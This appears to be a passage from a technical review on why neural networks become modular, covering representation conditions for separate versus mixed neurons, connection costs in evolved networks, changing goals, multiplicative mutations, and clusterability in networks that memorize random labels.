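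b² > b₁² + b₂²

In both rows of this table, the two factors are uncorrelated and each neuron gives them weights of 1.

| Combinations that occur | b₁² + b₂² | b² | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | Separate neurons |
| (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1), (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | Mixed neurons |

In the second row, the two factors never reach their lowest values together, so a mixed neuron needs only a small bias.

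The general condition also covers correlated factors. Let sⱼ be the value of factor j, measured from its mean and with its sign chosen so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. The best representation keeps the factors in separate neurons if and only if, for every set of weights wⱼ that are not all zero,

(min Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ · mean(sⱼsₖ) > Σⱼ (wⱼ · min sⱼ)²

Each minimum is over the examples in the data. If the condition fails for even one set of weights, some neurons should mix factors. But the factors can be strongly correlated without violating the condition, as long as all the extreme combinations occur. For instance, if the two factors in the first row had a correlation of 0.6, the left side for weights of 1 and −1 would fall from 4 to 2.8, which is still above the 2 on the right side.

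Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing one point switched the best solution from separate to mixed neurons. They also tested the idea in non-linear networks, where their proof does not apply. In one task, the network received an image with one lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. Removing extreme combinations of the two answers made neurons much more mixed than adding correlations or removing examples from the middle did. Without the penalties on activity and weights, the neurons stayed mixed even when the two answers were independent.

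Another test used linear recurrent networks that tracked their own position in a room and their distance from a reward. Some rooms had rewards in random places and others had them in one of two fixed places. The neurons remained separate as the share of rooms with fixed rewards grew, and became mixed only when every room had fixed rewards. The proof assumes that the network reproduces the factors perfectly, which gives very rare combinations too much influence. When the researchers allowed some error, the best representation ignored extremely rare combinations.

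The paired-image results of Filan and colleagues fit this theory well. Two unrelated digits can form all 100 pairs of classes, while two digits of the same class can form only ten. The theory predicts separate neurons for the unrelated digits, and relative clusterability was higher for them in every comparison. However, the unrelated digits also required the network to read both halves of the image, and the main results came from networks with no penalty on activity. A third dataset could separate these explanations by keeping the addition task and including every pair of digits, but making matching pairs far more common. If the range of combinations is what matters, networks trained on this dataset should be about as clusterable as those trained on unrelated digits.

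### The cost of connections

Connections can also use up resources. Nerve fibres take up space and energy, and neuroscientists have long suspected that brains are modular partly because evolution kept their wiring short. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested this in simulated evolution. Small networks took eight pixels as input and had to output whether both the left and the right half contained a pattern of interest. In each generation, fitter networks left more copies, with random changes.

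In 50 runs, only correct answers counted towards fitness. In another 50, a low connection cost counted as well, although it affected selection only a quarter of the time. The cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The table shows the results after 25,000 generations.

| Measure | Correct answers only | With connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
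| Separate nodes that solve each half perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |

Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results. Networks evolved with a connection cost also adapted faster when the question changed to whether either half contained a pattern. Starting from perfect performance on the first question, they took a median of three generations to adapt, compared with 65 for networks evolved without the cost.

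The difference in Q probably overstates the effect. Sparse networks can reach a high Q by chance, and the networks with a connection cost had fewer connections. Q also rose on a task that required all eight pixels at once and had no separate parts. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* found that low-cost networks tended to be more modular even among randomly generated networks that had not evolved. The separation of the left and right inputs is better evidence, because it matches the parts of the task.

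Pruning, like a connection cost, leaves a network with few connections. Most of the resulting fall in n-cut came from sparsity alone, much as random networks with a low connection cost are more modular. But pruning removes a fixed share of weights, however useful they are, so training before pruning doesn't favor solutions that need fewer connections. In the evolutionary experiment, selection favored such solutions from the start.

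An L1 penalty is closer to a connection cost, because every weight adds to the loss throughout training. If the theory carried over directly, L1 should produce the clearest clusters. Its effect on single weights in Shi and colleagues' five-rule network fits this prediction. But the image classifiers are a poor test, because detached groups in their shuffled copies distort the comparison.

### Goals that change and changes that scale

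Kashtan and Alon (2005) proposed instead that modules evolve when goals keep changing but are made of the same parts. For example, a network might alternate between reporting whether both halves of an image contain a pattern and whether either half does. A network with a separate detector for each half only has to change how it combines their outputs. In their simulations, the modules matched the shared parts of the goals, and evolution quickly rewired the modules after each change.

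*Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that changing goals produce modularity only when they change at certain rates, and that they can fail to do so in other types of network. Clune and colleagues found that a connection cost with a fixed goal produced about as much modularity as changing goals did at their best, and that combining a connection cost with changing goals produced more than either alone.

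Changing goals cannot explain the clusters in ordinary image classifiers, because the task stays the same even though each training step uses different examples. The theory is more relevant to networks that learn a series of tasks with common parts. It fits the finding that recurrent networks trained on tasks incrementally were more modular than those trained on all of them at once.

Modules can also evolve with a fixed goal and no penalty for connections, depending on how mutations change the connections. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) compared mutations that add a random number to a connection with mutations that multiply it by a random number, in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*. They evolved pairs of matrices whose product had to match a target. When the target had separate blocks, both kinds of mutation reached it. Multiplying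 produced matrices with matching blocks, but adding generally did not.

In the simplest example, two numbers must add up to 1. With additive mutations, the solutions spread out along the whole line. With multiplicative mutations, they gathered near (0, 1) and (1, 0), because a number near zero can change only slightly. Modules likewise appeared with activity-dependent noise but not with additive noise, so in both cases the random changes had to grow with the quantity they affected. The mechanisms differ, though. Multiplicative mutations tend to trap small connections near zero, while activity-dependent noise penalizes mixed solutions more heavily.

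### Clusters from memorized noise

None of these theories explains why MLPs that memorized random labels were at least as clusterable, relative to their shuffled copies, as MLPs trained on real images. The memorization task has no independent parts and its goal never changed, and the clearest results came from networks trained with no dropout and no penalty on activity or connections. Pruning alone doesn't explain the result either, because pruned networks that had failed to learn the labels were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies.

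One possible explanation is that gradient descent itself has a mild version of the multiplicative effect. If a path with two weights, u followed by v, adds uvx to an output when the input is x, the gradient for u is proportional to v. So u changes a tenth as fast when v is 0.1 as when v is 1, and a path that is already strong tends to grow faster than a weak one. Neurons with strong incoming weights could then end up with strong outgoing weights too. Shuffling each layer separately would destroy this alignment. Networks that cannot learn their labels would show little of this effect, because no path would receive a consistent signal to grow.

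This is a conjecture, and the effect would have to be weak, since Qian and colleagues found no modules in networks trained by gradient descent without noise. The alignment also might not lower the n-cut, because very uneven neurons can raise it. A simple test would be to train networks to memorize the same random labels from larger initial weights. If this explanation is right, the gap to the shuffled copies should shrink, because weak paths would start with larger gradients and the weights would need to change less.
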